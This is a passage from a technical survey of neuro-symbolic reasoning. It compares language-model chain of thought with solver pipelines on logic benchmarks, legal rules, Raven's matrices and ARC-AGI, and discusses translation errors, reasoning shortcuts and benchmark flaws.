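These results differ from those of Olausson and colleagues, who found in 2023 that LINC improved accuracy in nearly every setting they tried. Small models have probably improved faster at chain of thought than at writing logic.

The samples are too small to settle much about individual models. Each problem in the set of 81 counts for 1.2 points, and chain of thought's lead with Mistral on the full set comes from seven problems. Bansal and colleagues left out larger models because they lacked the computing power, and nobody seems to have published a replication with stronger ones. Chain of thought was about as stable as LINC on both Qwen models and Gemma, so its sensitivity to odd nouns may be mostly a weakness of particular older models. Stronger models also translate better, which could remove much of LINC's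 disadvantage.

### How a translation goes wrong

Some translation errors stop the prover from running. Bansal and colleagues found two common kinds in the FOLIO translations: malformed formulas, such as those missing a parenthesis, and predicates used with different numbers of arguments, such as Likes(x, y) and Likes(x). A program can detect both, but retries mostly fixed only the grammar, as with Logic-LM.

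Errors of meaning are harder to find because the prover still runs normally. The table shows how some of these errors would affect the answer to the question of whether Ada, an injured bird, wears a ring.

| Error | English sentence | What the model writes | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept under two names | Every animal housed at the sanctuary wears a ring. | Housed(x) → Ring(x), although another rule uses Sanctuary(x) | "Uncertain" instead of "true" |
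| Lost quantifier | Some animals at the sanctuary wear rings. | Sanctuary(x) → Ring(x) | "True" instead of "uncertain" |
| Lost negation | No animal at the sanctuary wears a ring. | Sanctuary(x) → Ring(x) | "True" instead of "false" |
| Invented premise | (None) | Ring(Ada) | "True", whatever the other premises are |

In the first row, the prover correctly derives Sanctuary(Ada) and then stops, because the rule about rings applies only to animals that satisfy Housed. An unstated premise, such as the fact that a broken wing is an injury, breaks the chain in the same way if no formula includes it. In the second row, the formula omits the quantifier for "some". Provers commonly treat a variable without a quantifier as "every *x*", so a statement about some animals becomes a rule about all of them. The prover then validly proves something that the English text doesn't support.

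Bansal and colleagues give a real example involving a wild turkey called Tom. The premises list six kinds of wild turkey and rule out five, so Tom must be the sixth, an ocellated turkey. A good translation uses one predicate for each kind, such as EasternWildTurkey(Tom), and the prover returns "true". A faulty translation uses one notation for the list of kinds and another for the facts about Tom, WildTurkeyType(Tom, EasternWildTurkey). No formula connects the two, so the prover returns "uncertain".

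Mismatches like this help explain why LINC and NSCoT answered "uncertain" too often. Chain of thought instead tended to answer "true" or "false" when the premises didn't settle the question.

### Varied wording and irrelevant sentences

The implausible nouns in the 81 FOLIO problems were easy for LINC because each replacement was consistent. A translator can write Teapot(x) as easily as Bird(x), and the meaning of the word doesn't affect the proof. Ordinary writing is less consistent and may switch from "students" to "pupils" between sentences.

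Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, rewrote five logic benchmarks so that repeated concepts appeared in different words, and had people check that the meaning was unchanged. GPT-4's average accuracy with a solver fell from 87.7% to 57.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 86.3% to 48.8%. Most of the new errors were in the logic, not the grammar. In an earlier trial with GPT-4, replacing names with pronouns or indirect descriptions hurt performance most, followed by using synonyms. Grammatical changes, such as from active to passive, hurt it less.

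Telling the models to use consistent symbols, with examples, made no significant difference. Having the model keep a running table of which expressions refer to each concept did help. When a new expression partly overlapped with an old one, the model split it, so "popular show" became Popular(x) ∧ Show(x) and remained connected to Show(x). With the table, GPT-4 recovered to 80.9% and DeepSeek-V3 to 80.1%. The small Llama 3 8B often couldn't follow the method from examples alone, but training it on the method improved its results on every benchmark. These comparisons are all between solver pipelines, so they don't show how much accuracy chain of thought would have lost on the same rewritten problems.

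Outside benchmarks, wording may be inconsistent. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, describes a tool meant to find contradictions among stored notes by translating them into logic. It failed because no program could determine in general whether two differently worded sentences meant the same thing. Goedecke recommended having a language model compare the notes directly. This is only an anecdote, but in this task the logic is trivial and most of the difficulty is in the translation.

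Irrelevant sentences can also lower accuracy when a solver is used. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) added such sentences to 520 short logic problems and tested seven models. Average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74% without a solver, but fell by 4 to 11 points from about the same level when the models translated the problems for a solver. Facts from Wikipedia had little effect, apparently because the models left them out of the translation. Sentences that looked like logic, such as "all dresses are clothes" or "true is not false", did more harm because the models made grammatical errors when trying to formalize them.

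The strict scoring contributed to that loss, since the system guessed at random when the solver couldn't read a translation. When the solver could read it, the solver route was usually more accurate than the models alone, so it would be sensible to switch to chain of thought after a failed translation, as Logic-LM does. The weakness may also mainly affect smaller models. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues on longer deductions, irrelevant material didn't hurt the solver route more than it hurt chain of thought.

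Hoppe and colleagues also inserted a single "not" that contradicted common sense and reversed the correct answer. Both approaches lost 12 to 13 points on average. The solver could still run the translations, so its losses probably came from models mistranslating the negation. GPT-4o-mini's loss also depended on the notation, at 20 points with textbook logical symbols but only 12 with a format designed for theorem provers. LINC's robustness therefore doesn't extend to every surprising premise, because a translator can copy an odd noun without understanding it but has to put a "not" in the right place.

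### Supplying premises that the text leaves out

People rarely state facts they expect a reader to know. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from a children's reading exercise. The text says that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the question is whether this happens because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A solver returns "unknown" because the text doesn't mention that white surfaces reflect light. Finding the unstated facts that would settle a question is a form of abductive reasoning.

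Their system, ARGOS, has a language model suggest these facts and a solver work out the consequences:

1. The solver derives everything that the premises already imply. If this settles the question, ARGOS stops.
2. Otherwise, the language model writes five chains of thought, and ARGOS accepts their answer if enough of them agree. It requires unanimity at first and less agreement in later rounds.
3. If they disagree too much, the model takes one or two established facts and suggests a consequence, such as that a white coat reflects the sun.
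4. The model rates the suggestion for plausibility and relevance. If it passes, it becomes a new premise, and ARGOS returns to the first step.

The tests used true-or-false questions. In the logic benchmarks, the researchers had removed some of the information needed for a proof. CLUTRR contains puzzles about family relationships, and QUAIL tests reading comprehension.

| Method | FOLIO: Llama 3 8B | FOLIO: Llama 3 70B | CLUTRR: 8B | CLUTRR: 70B | QUAIL: 8B | QUAIL: 70B |
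|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone (SatLM) | 43% | 43% | 50% | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| Vote among 20 chains of thought | 71% | 77% | 69% | 69% | 68% | 75% |
| ARGOS | 81% | 80% | 76% | 78% | 82% | 80% |

SatLM scored near 50% because the test removes premises that the proofs need, and a solver can't prove a conclusion without them. ARGOS's lead over voting is more informative, although the setup favored ARGOS. Claude Opus 4 wrote the formulas for benchmarks that lacked them, and it is much stronger than the Llama models that wrote the chains of thought. The researchers also discarded failed translations. When they included these for the 8B model, ARGOS's accuracy fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on QUAIL, but stayed above voting.

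People don't always agree on what is common sense. If an invitation to a birthday party doesn't mention gifts, some guests would assume that they should bring one and others wouldn't. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, therefore defined the right answer as the one that most people would reach. Their system, PACS, samples many sets of assumptions, each standing for one person's beliefs, and estimates the proportion that support the conclusion:

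```
estimate = (1/K) · Σ 1[ S and Lₖ together imply c ]
```

Here *S* is the set of stated premises, *Lₖ* is the *k*-th set of assumptions, *c* is the conclusion and *K* is the number of samples. The bracket equals 1 when the implication holds and 0 otherwise. PACS answers "true" if the estimate is above one half. It favours assumptions that leave fewer possibilities open, to keep the proofs short.

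One of its tests used a version of FOLIO in which people had replaced words inconsistently, for example changing "professor" to "teacher" in only part of a problem. Inconsistent naming blocks a solver in the same way as a missing premise, because either consistent names or a rule that professors are teachers would complete the proof. With Llama 3.3 70B, PACS scored 88%, ARGOS 80% and a vote among chains of thought 77%. On CosmosQA, where questions typically need fewer steps, PACS had a smaller lead over the vote, 91% to 90%.

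GPT-OSS-120B, a newer reasoning model, scored 82% on the altered FOLIO when its answers were put to a vote, the same as PACS with Llama 3 8B. So a solver can still help a small model a great deal when premises are missing, provided the language model is allowed to add premises. But GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025 and was never among the strongest models, so the result doesn't show that the leading models of late 2026 would benefit from a solver.

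### Legal and administrative rules

Statutes seem well suited to a solver because they consist of explicit rules, but someone first has to turn pages of legal English into formulas. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 6,232 problems about US taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each problem includes the relevant rules and the facts of a case. A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and let a Prolog system compute the answer.

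The main results cover a hard subset of each domain. The table gives GPT-5.1's scores. For tax owed and baggage fees, the score is the percentage of correct amounts. For the other tasks, which have two possible answers, it is the F1 score averaged over both answers. Random guessing gets about 50 on this measure.

| Task | Hard problems | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
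|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Whether a claim about tax is correct | 30 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Housing law | 78 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |

Prolog helped GPT-5.1 when the answer was an amount of money, but it didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated the tax owed correctly 41.2% of the time when it answered directly and 21.9% with Prolog and no examples. Seven of the eight general-purpose models did better on claims about tax when they answered directly. All eight did better on housing law with Prolog, but every housing score was below chance. Many of the uncertainty ranges extend 10 to 19 points either way, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

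On the baggage-fee problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.2% when it answered directly, 5.7% with Prolog alone and 85.8% with Prolog and worked examples. The direct method had no examples, so this isn't a fair test of the solver's contribution. Every case uses the same baggage policy, so an example program probably shows the model how to encode many of the rules it needs.

The choice of problems could have favoured either approach. Dou and colleagues kept a problem only if their pipeline could produce a Prolog program that gave the right answer, which removed cases that were too difficult to formalize. They then picked candidates for the hard subsets from problems where at least one attempt to write Prolog had failed, which puts the solver route at a disadvantage. That selection used o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so GPT-5.1's results are probably less distorted than theirs.

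The errors also varied by domain. Among housing problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. When calculating tax owed, the most common error was encoding the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. Baggage errors were mostly numerical, such as mistakes in working out the cheapest way to count the bags.

Solvers have a clearer advantage when people supply the rules in formal notation. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CPUNeSy* on legal questions that take two to four steps. The language model may add only basic facts from a fixed list, so it can't insert the conclusion as a premise. On tests in law and formal mathematics, the system scored up to 35 points higher than methods without a solver, mostly because the solver carried out the deduction.

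The restriction can't prevent the model from misreading a basic fact. For questions about contracts, Li, Qiu and colleagues therefore took a vote between two translations and then checked the facts against the contract again. With DeepSeek, this check removed a quarter of the wrong answers that remained after the vote, but the system also left more questions unanswered.

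## Raven's matrices: finding the rule in a visual puzzle

Raven's progressive matrices are an intelligence test without words. Each puzzle is a grid of pictures with one missing, and the test-taker has to find the pattern and choose the picture that completes it. On a computer-generated version of the test, GPT-4 solved 93.2% of the simplest puzzles when it received the pictures' attributes as text. Its accuracy fell to 76.6% when researchers lengthened the rows and widened the range of attribute values. A neuro-symbolic solver given the same information fell only from 98.4% to 90.6%. But the solver's design suited these puzzles unusually well, and GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any steps.

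### One puzzle and its rules

The table describes a puzzle in the style of RAVEN, a set of 70,000 generated matrices. Each panel contains one object, and numbers stand for its size and shade.

| | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Triangle, size 1, shade 9 | Triangle, size 2, shade 0 | Triangle, size 3, shade 9 |
| Row 2 | Square, size 3, shade 6 | Square, size 4, shade 3 | Square, size 5, shade 9 |
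| Row 3 | Circle, size 2, shade 4 | Circle, size 3, shade 1 | ? |

The answer is a circle of size 4 and shade 5, because each attribute follows its own rule along the rows. Shape stays constant, size goes up by one (a "progression"), and the third shade is the sum of the first two ("arithmetic"). RAVEN has one other type of rule, "distribute three", in which the same three values appear in every row in a different order. Some puzzles have up to nine objects in a panel, and rules can also govern the number and positions of the objects. The test-taker chooses from eight candidate panels, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

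### Inferring the rule from uncertain perception

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, introduced PrAE, a hybrid that solves such a puzzle in four steps:

1. A neural network examines each panel separately and outputs a probability for every possible shape, size and shade.
2. For each attribute, a symbolic component computes how probable each rule is.
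3. It applies the most probable rule to the last row, which gives probabilities for the missing panel.
4. It compares this prediction with the network's reading of each candidate and chooses the closest match.

The second step uses the formula

```
P(rule) ∝ Σ P(v₁) · P(v₂) · … · P(v₈)
```

where v₁ to v₈ are possible values in the eight visible panels, and the sum covers every combination that obeys the rule. The third step is similar. Suppose the network gives the first circle a 90% chance of shade 4 and a 10% chance of shade 5, and gives the second an 80% chance of shade 1 and a 20% chance of shade 2. Under the arithmetic rule, the missing panel has shade 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, shade 6 with probability 26% and shade 7 with probability 2%.

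The sum in the second step has an enormous number of terms when panels contain many objects. Nine positions allow 511 arrangements, and "distribute three" can apply to these in about 265 million ways. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) replaced the search with arithmetic on long vectors. Its system, NVSA, represents a number *v* by *e*ᵛ, the result of combining *v* copies of a random vector *e*. Combining *e*⁴ with *e*¹ gives *e*⁵, just as 4 + 1 = 5. An uncertain value becomes a weighted sum of such vectors, so one operation covers every combination.

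Given the true attributes, NVSA solved 2,000 puzzles with up to nine objects per panel in about an hour, with 96.9% accuracy. An exhaustive version of PrAE took almost 11 days and reached 97.5%. Perception is much harder for NVSA than reasoning. When it has to work from images, its accuracy on this layout is 54.3%, according to *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024). PrAE has the same weakness, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to small uncertainties about each object adding up.

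### Scoring the candidates, and a flaw in RAVEN

An end-to-end network typically places each candidate in the empty cell, scores the completed grid and chooses the candidate with the highest score. Training raises the score of the correct candidate. The network never has to identify a rule or predict the missing panel.

This let networks exploit a flaw in RAVEN, whose designers made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the correct answer. In the puzzle above, most candidates would be circles, most would have size 4 and most would have shade 5. A network could therefore find the answer by choosing the most typical candidate, without using the matrix. One network, CoPINet, scored higher when given only the candidates than when given the whole puzzle.

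I-RAVEN is a corrected version of RAVEN in which the right values are no more common among the candidate answers than wrong ones. Most of the earlier networks scored below 50% on it. PrAE and NVSA could not have used the flaw in RAVEN, because they predict the missing panel before comparing it with the candidates. When Zhang and colleagues trained systems on one layout and tested them on all seven, CoPINet scored 53.0% on RAVEN and 22.8% on I-RAVEN, while PrAE scored 65.0% and 77.0%.

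End-to-end networks can still do well on the corrected puzzles if they train on every layout. SCL, a network designed for these matrices, averaged 84.3% on I-RAVEN, compared with 88.1% for NVSA. On puzzles with one object per panel, SCL scored 99.9%.

### Language models against a solver that learns its rules

PrAE and NVSA use rules written by people, but ARLC, introduced by Camposampiero and colleagues, can learn the rules. Each rule in ARLC is an equation that adds the values in some panels and subtracts the values in others, and training determines which values are added and which are subtracted. "Arithmetic" becomes "third = first + second", and "distribute three" becomes "third = total of another row − first − second".

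In the puzzle above, both equations fit the shades in the two complete rows, because each row adds up to 18. ARLC's equations are long enough to also check whether the first row and the first column have the same total, as "distribute three" requires. Here the totals are 18 and 19, so that rule doesn't fit.

ARLC applies one set of rules to every attribute, so it can recognize a progression in size after seeing progressions only in other attributes. It scored at least 98.6% on combinations of rule and attribute that were missing from training, while an ordinary neural network scored between 14.8% and 75.0%.

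*Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) compared ARLC with GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B on single-object puzzles. ARLC received the true attributes, and the language models received them as text, in rows of numbers such as "8, 2, 6", so none of the three had to interpret an image. The paper also introduced I-RAVEN-X, which has ten panels per row instead of three and up to 1,000 possible values per attribute instead of at most ten.

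| Puzzles | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | ARLC, learned rules | ARLC, hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 93.2% | 85.0% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| I-RAVEN-X, 50 values | 82.2% | 76.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| I-RAVEN-X, 100 values | 79.6% | 73.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| I-RAVEN-X, 1,000 values | 76.6% | 74.2% | 90.6% | 99.7% |

GPT-4 struggled with arithmetic. On I-RAVEN, it predicted the right value 73.6% of the time under the arithmetic rule and at least 99.5% of the time under the other rules. With ten panels and 1,000 values, its accuracy on arithmetic fell to 8.4%. The accuracy of ARLC's learned rules on arithmetic also fell in these larger puzzles, from 99.9% to 61.6%. On I-RAVEN, almost half of GPT-4's arithmetic errors were consistent with a rule that fitted only the last row. For example, a model that ignores the earlier rows might continue "8, 7" with 6.

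Much of this result comes from the prompts, which required the models to return only the missing numbers. GPT-4 therefore had to add or subtract up to nine numbers without a chain of thought, whereas addition is built into ARLC's vectors. The experiment shows that GPT-4 was bad at long sums in a single pass, but it is weak evidence about whether a reasoning model could find the rule.

In other ways the setup helped the language models. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, took a vote among seven answers, and had an ordinary program select the candidate that matched best. When GPT-4 chose among the eight candidates itself, with all the attributes in one prompt, it scored 56.0%. SCL, a specialized neural network, scored 99.9% on the same type of puzzle from images, which shows that the gap was between a general model and specialized ones, not between neural and neuro-symbolic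 systems as such.

### Newer models and puzzles shown as images

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) has since tested much stronger models on matrix puzzles shown as images, 141 with abstract shapes and 146 with real objects. These puzzles resemble Raven's but don't come from RAVEN, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| Model | Abstract shapes | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
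| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 44.0% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| People | 88.3% | 96.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored within about eight points of people on abstract matrices, and stronger models have appeared since. It scored slightly higher, at 85.1%, with less reasoning effort, but this may be chance because there were so few puzzles and only one run each.

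To separate perception from reasoning, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had models describe some of the real-object puzzles, including matrices, before solving them. The strongest models answered 9% to 12% of the puzzles incorrectly even when their descriptions were right, so better vision alone would not remove every error. When the reasoning model o3 could crop and rotate images and run Python code, its accuracy on abstract matrices rose from 35.5% to 46.8%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the code and how much from a better view of the image.

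No neuro-symbolic solver took part in this test. PrAE and ARLC would need someone to list the attributes of the new puzzles first.

### What people supplied in advance

The hybrids differ in how much they had to learn.

| System | Attributes | Rules | Information used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE and NVSA | People listed them; a network learned to recognize them | People wrote them | Correct answers, and which rule governed each attribute |
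| ARLC, learned rules | People supplied the true values | Learned, but only as sums and differences | True values in the third panel of each row |
| SLOT-DWN | Learned | Learned | Unlabelled images, then correct answers |

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* presents SLOT-DWN, a system designed to work without these built-in lists. A neural network first learns to divide images into objects by reconstructing the images, much as in Aloe. The system then converts each object's vector into a string of zeros and ones. Small truth tables compare corresponding bits from each pair of objects, and further truth tables combine the results. The system counts the ones in the final output for each candidate answer and chooses the candidate with the highest count. Training fills in the truth tables, which are fixed afterwards.

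The researchers tested SLOT-DWN on matrices they made themselves, not on RAVEN. In these matrices, one to three attributes follow patterns along rows, columns or diagonals. Training used simple geometric shapes, and one of the tests used unfamiliar shapes such as stars and card suits. Each table cell gives accuracy on familiar shapes, then on unfamiliar ones.

| System | One pattern | Two patterns | Three patterns |
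|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4% → 83.8% | 84.7% → 75.9% | 80.3% → 70.4% |
| OCRA, a transformer over objects | 98.3% → 87.5% | 88.5% → 79.1% | 84.8% → 76.9% |
| Slot-Abstractor, also attention-based | 99.5% → 92.3% | 92.1% → 80.0% | 88.3% → 78.3% |

Both attention-based systems did better than SLOT-DWN throughout, and all three lost about the same amount of accuracy on unfamiliar shapes. Truth tables therefore gave no advantage in transferring these rules. SLOT-DWN's reasoning stage needed about 400 times less computation than Slot-Abstractor's, but finding the objects takes far more computation than either system's reasoning, so the total saving is only about 2%.

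SLOT-DWN did better than OCRA on simpler tasks with very little variety in training. On judging whether two objects were the same, it scored 98.6% after training on only five objects, compared with 88.0% for OCRA. On a "distribute three" task with only four training objects, and without reordered versions of the first row, it scored 57.9% and OCRA scored 27.4%.

Some knowledge is still built in. The designers decided that the first truth tables should compare matching bits, and that the objects should always arrive in order of position. On another version of the "distribute three" task, learning the connections instead lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 67.1%, and leaving the objects unsorted lowered it to 56.3%. These choices are more general than a list of shapes and rules, although they don't cover every kind of visual puzzle. (ARC-AGI, the subject of the next section, has no fixed list of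 rules.)

### Right answers from wrong symbols

PrAE had no labels for size, so its network had to learn sizes indirectly. On single-object I-RAVEN puzzles, the network recognized the size correctly 69% of the time, yet PrAE identified the rule for size 99% of the time. One possible reason is that a consistent mistake can preserve the rule. If the network reads every size as one step too large, 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, which is still a progression.

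*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) examines the causes of reasoning shortcuts, in which a hybrid system reaches the right answers using the wrong symbols. More training on the same examples can't correct a shortcut, because there is no error left to reduce.

Suppose a hybrid learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone, and images of 1 and 2 appear only together, with the label "3". Swapping their meanings costs nothing, because 2 + 1 is also 3. For simple cases like this, Marconato and colleagues count the readings that fit:

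```
number of readings that fit = Σ 1[ y(α(g)) = y(g) for every training example g ]
```

Here *g* is the true set of symbols in an example, *y* is the answer that the rules give, and α is a possible way of reading the symbols. The sum covers every α, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the network could read the images of 1 and 2 as 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 0 and 3, or 3 and 0. All four readings fit, but the last three are shortcuts.

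More examples help only if they rule out the wrong readings. A pair of 1s with the label "2" would settle this case. A larger example in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) has the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. A system could get all four right while reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7, because four equations can't determine five unknown digits.

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on three kinds of hybrid. The first was to make the network read each digit separately. When the network saw both images together, 83% to 100% of the systems with near-perfect answers had learned a shortcut, even though training included every pair of digits. This happened because such a network can read 3 and 5 as 4 and 4. No system learned a shortcut when the same network read each image alone.

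This remedy was not enough when training covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The hybrids' F1 scores were 85% to 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits. Neither labelling some of the digits nor making the system reconstruct the images solved the problem by itself. Combining the labels with a penalty for using some digits more than others raised the digit score to 88% and 99% in two hybrids, but only to 42% in the third.

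Training on a second task can also remove shortcuts, because a reading must then give the right answer to both tasks. On a small set of digit pairs, hybrids that learned only sums scored about zero at identifying the digits, while those that learned sums and products together scored 98% or higher. Products would not help with the pair of 1 and 2, because swapping the two numbers changes neither their sum nor their product.

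The most direct remedy is to label all the symbols, but this is expensive and can make the answers slightly worse. On real driving scenes, a hybrid scored 71.4% for choosing actions but only 39.4% for recognizing the 21 facts behind them, such as whether the road was clear. Training with labels for those facts raised the score for recognizing them to 60.5% but lowered the score for choosing actions to 68.2%.

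## ARC-AGI: writing a program or predicting the answer

Every puzzle in ARC-AGI has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules into a solver in advance, as the designers of PrAE did for Raven's matrices. A system can either search for a program that reproduces the puzzle's examples or predict the answer directly. In a 2026 experiment with one language model, direct prediction solved 93 of 120 puzzles and the best program method solved 68, but programs solved seven puzzles that direct prediction missed. AlexNot, a program search with no neural network, solved about 13% of the same puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost.

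### The puzzles and their three versions

The researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and produce the exact "after" grid for a new input. Here is a simplified version of a real puzzle, with Y for yellow, B for light blue and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

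. Y . . . Y Y        Y . . . Y . .        . Y . . Y Y Y
Y Y Y . . . .        Y . . Y Y Y .        Y Y Y . Y Y Y
. Y . . Y . .        . . . . Y . .        . Y . . . . .

becomes              becomes              becomes

. B . . . Y Y        Y . . . B . .
B B B . . . .        Y . . B B B .               ?
. B . . Y . .        . . . . B . .
```

The rule is to recolour every yellow plus sign light blue, so the block of six cells on the right of the test grid stays yellow.

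*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains how the versions differ. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, dropped the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to learn the rules and the goal by playing.

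ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark and its yearly contest, keeps the semi-private and private sets hidden. The contest's public leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private set, while scores on the private set decide the prizes. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that a contest system must run offline on four mid-range graphics processors for at most twelve hours and may give two answers for each test grid.

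### Induction and transduction

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls the program route "induction". For the puzzle above, a system might find this program:

```
for every yellow cell with yellow cells above, below, left and right:
    recolour all five cells light blue
```

A computer can run the program on the examples and reject it if any output is wrong. A program that passes can still be wrong. "Recolour the largest yellow cluster" also reproduces both examples, but on the test grid it would recolour the block instead of the plus sign.

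In "transduction", the end-to-end neural approach, a network reads the examples and the test grid and writes the answer grid directly. It doesn't produce a program, so the system can't check its answer by running one on the examples. Induction combines a network with a symbolic component if a network writes the programs. The section on tools discusses whether this makes a language model neuro-symbolic.

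Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on the first version of ARC-AGI. They trained one neural model to write programs and another to predict the output grids directly, using the same architecture and synthetic puzzles for both. The two models mostly solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better when a puzzle needed precise computation or combined several concepts, while direct prediction worked better on fuzzier, perceptual concepts.

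The combination beat either model alone. It tried programs until one reproduced the examples, and if none did before time ran out, it predicted the answer directly. *ARC Prize 2024* reports the same pattern in the 2024 contest, where the best entries that used only one method scored around 40% and all the top entries used both.

### One language model, both routes

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set. For direct prediction, the model answered each test grid twelve times and submitted the two most common answers. For the program approach, it wrote programs using 91 functions that the researchers had designed after studying the training puzzles. In some runs, an evolutionary search then altered the model's programs and kept the versions that reproduced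 more of the examples.

| Method | Puzzles solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 93 |
| Best single program method | 68 |
| At least one program method | 72 |
| Direct prediction only | 28 |
| Programs only | 7 |
| Either route | 100 |

Direct prediction's larger budget of 16.7 model calls per puzzle doesn't explain its lead. With a single attempt at each test grid, or 1.4 calls per puzzle, it scored about as well as the evolutionary method did with five. The restricted language accounts for part of the gap. Allowing ordinary Python as well raised the number of puzzles solved by at least one program method from 72 to 81.

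The larger problem was programs that fitted the examples for the wrong reason, like the one that recolours the largest cluster. For 27 of the 28 puzzles that only direct prediction solved, the model or the search had found a program that reproduced every example but failed the test. Those puzzles also tended to have larger grids and more than one test grid, which gives a nearly correct rule more chances to fail.

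Writing programs saved model calls. A computer can test programs without calling the model again, so the evolutionary search solved about ten more puzzles than a single model call alone, with no further calls. A system could also stop as soon as it had two programs that fitted the examples and gave different answers. At the largest budget, this rule cut model calls by 38% without reducing accuracy.

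The 100 puzzles in the last row are an upper limit, since a real system has no sure way to pick the right route for each puzzle. Allowing two answers per test grid makes the choice easier. Nguyen and Trinh had a language model write a program after each direct answer, and they found that when the program passed the examples, its output was a very reliable second answer.

Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone would not be enough. Direct prediction has since scored 77% on the harder second version of ARC-AGI, which is evidence against that view, although the score is below the contest's 85% target.

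### Small networks and NVARC

Some researchers trained small networks from scratch on the puzzles instead of starting with a language model. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million. Both run the same layers repeatedly to improve a draft answer. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of ARC Prize's list of outside results, lists scores of 2.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.8% for the Tiny Recursive Model on the public set.

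The repeated layers may not be essential. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small, ordinary transformer on the same kind of data. The transformer matched the recursive models on ARC-AGI-1's public set and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, the network in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Training searches for the network that gives the shortest description of that puzzle, and this method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

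NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, is a language model of about 4 billion parameters that writes answer grids. It works in four steps:

1. Before the contest, the developers train the model on 3.26 million variants of puzzles, many of them synthetic.
2. For each test puzzle, the system trains the model a little more on that puzzle's examples.
3. The model generates several candidate grids.
4. The system also shows the model rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, and chooses the candidates that the model finds most probable across these views.

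NVARC scored 24.0% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The runner-up scored 16.5%. NVARC has no symbolic component when it runs, but some of its training puzzles came from RE-ARC, a collection of programs that generate new examples of known rules. Its training data therefore included people's knowledge of those rules.

### AlexNot: program search without a network

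Case and Danger built AlexNot to see how far a purely symbolic system could get. It searches for programs that compress the examples, meaning that a short program replaces a long list of cells. In simplified form, it tries to make this sum small:

```
complexity of the program + errors that the program leaves in the examples
```

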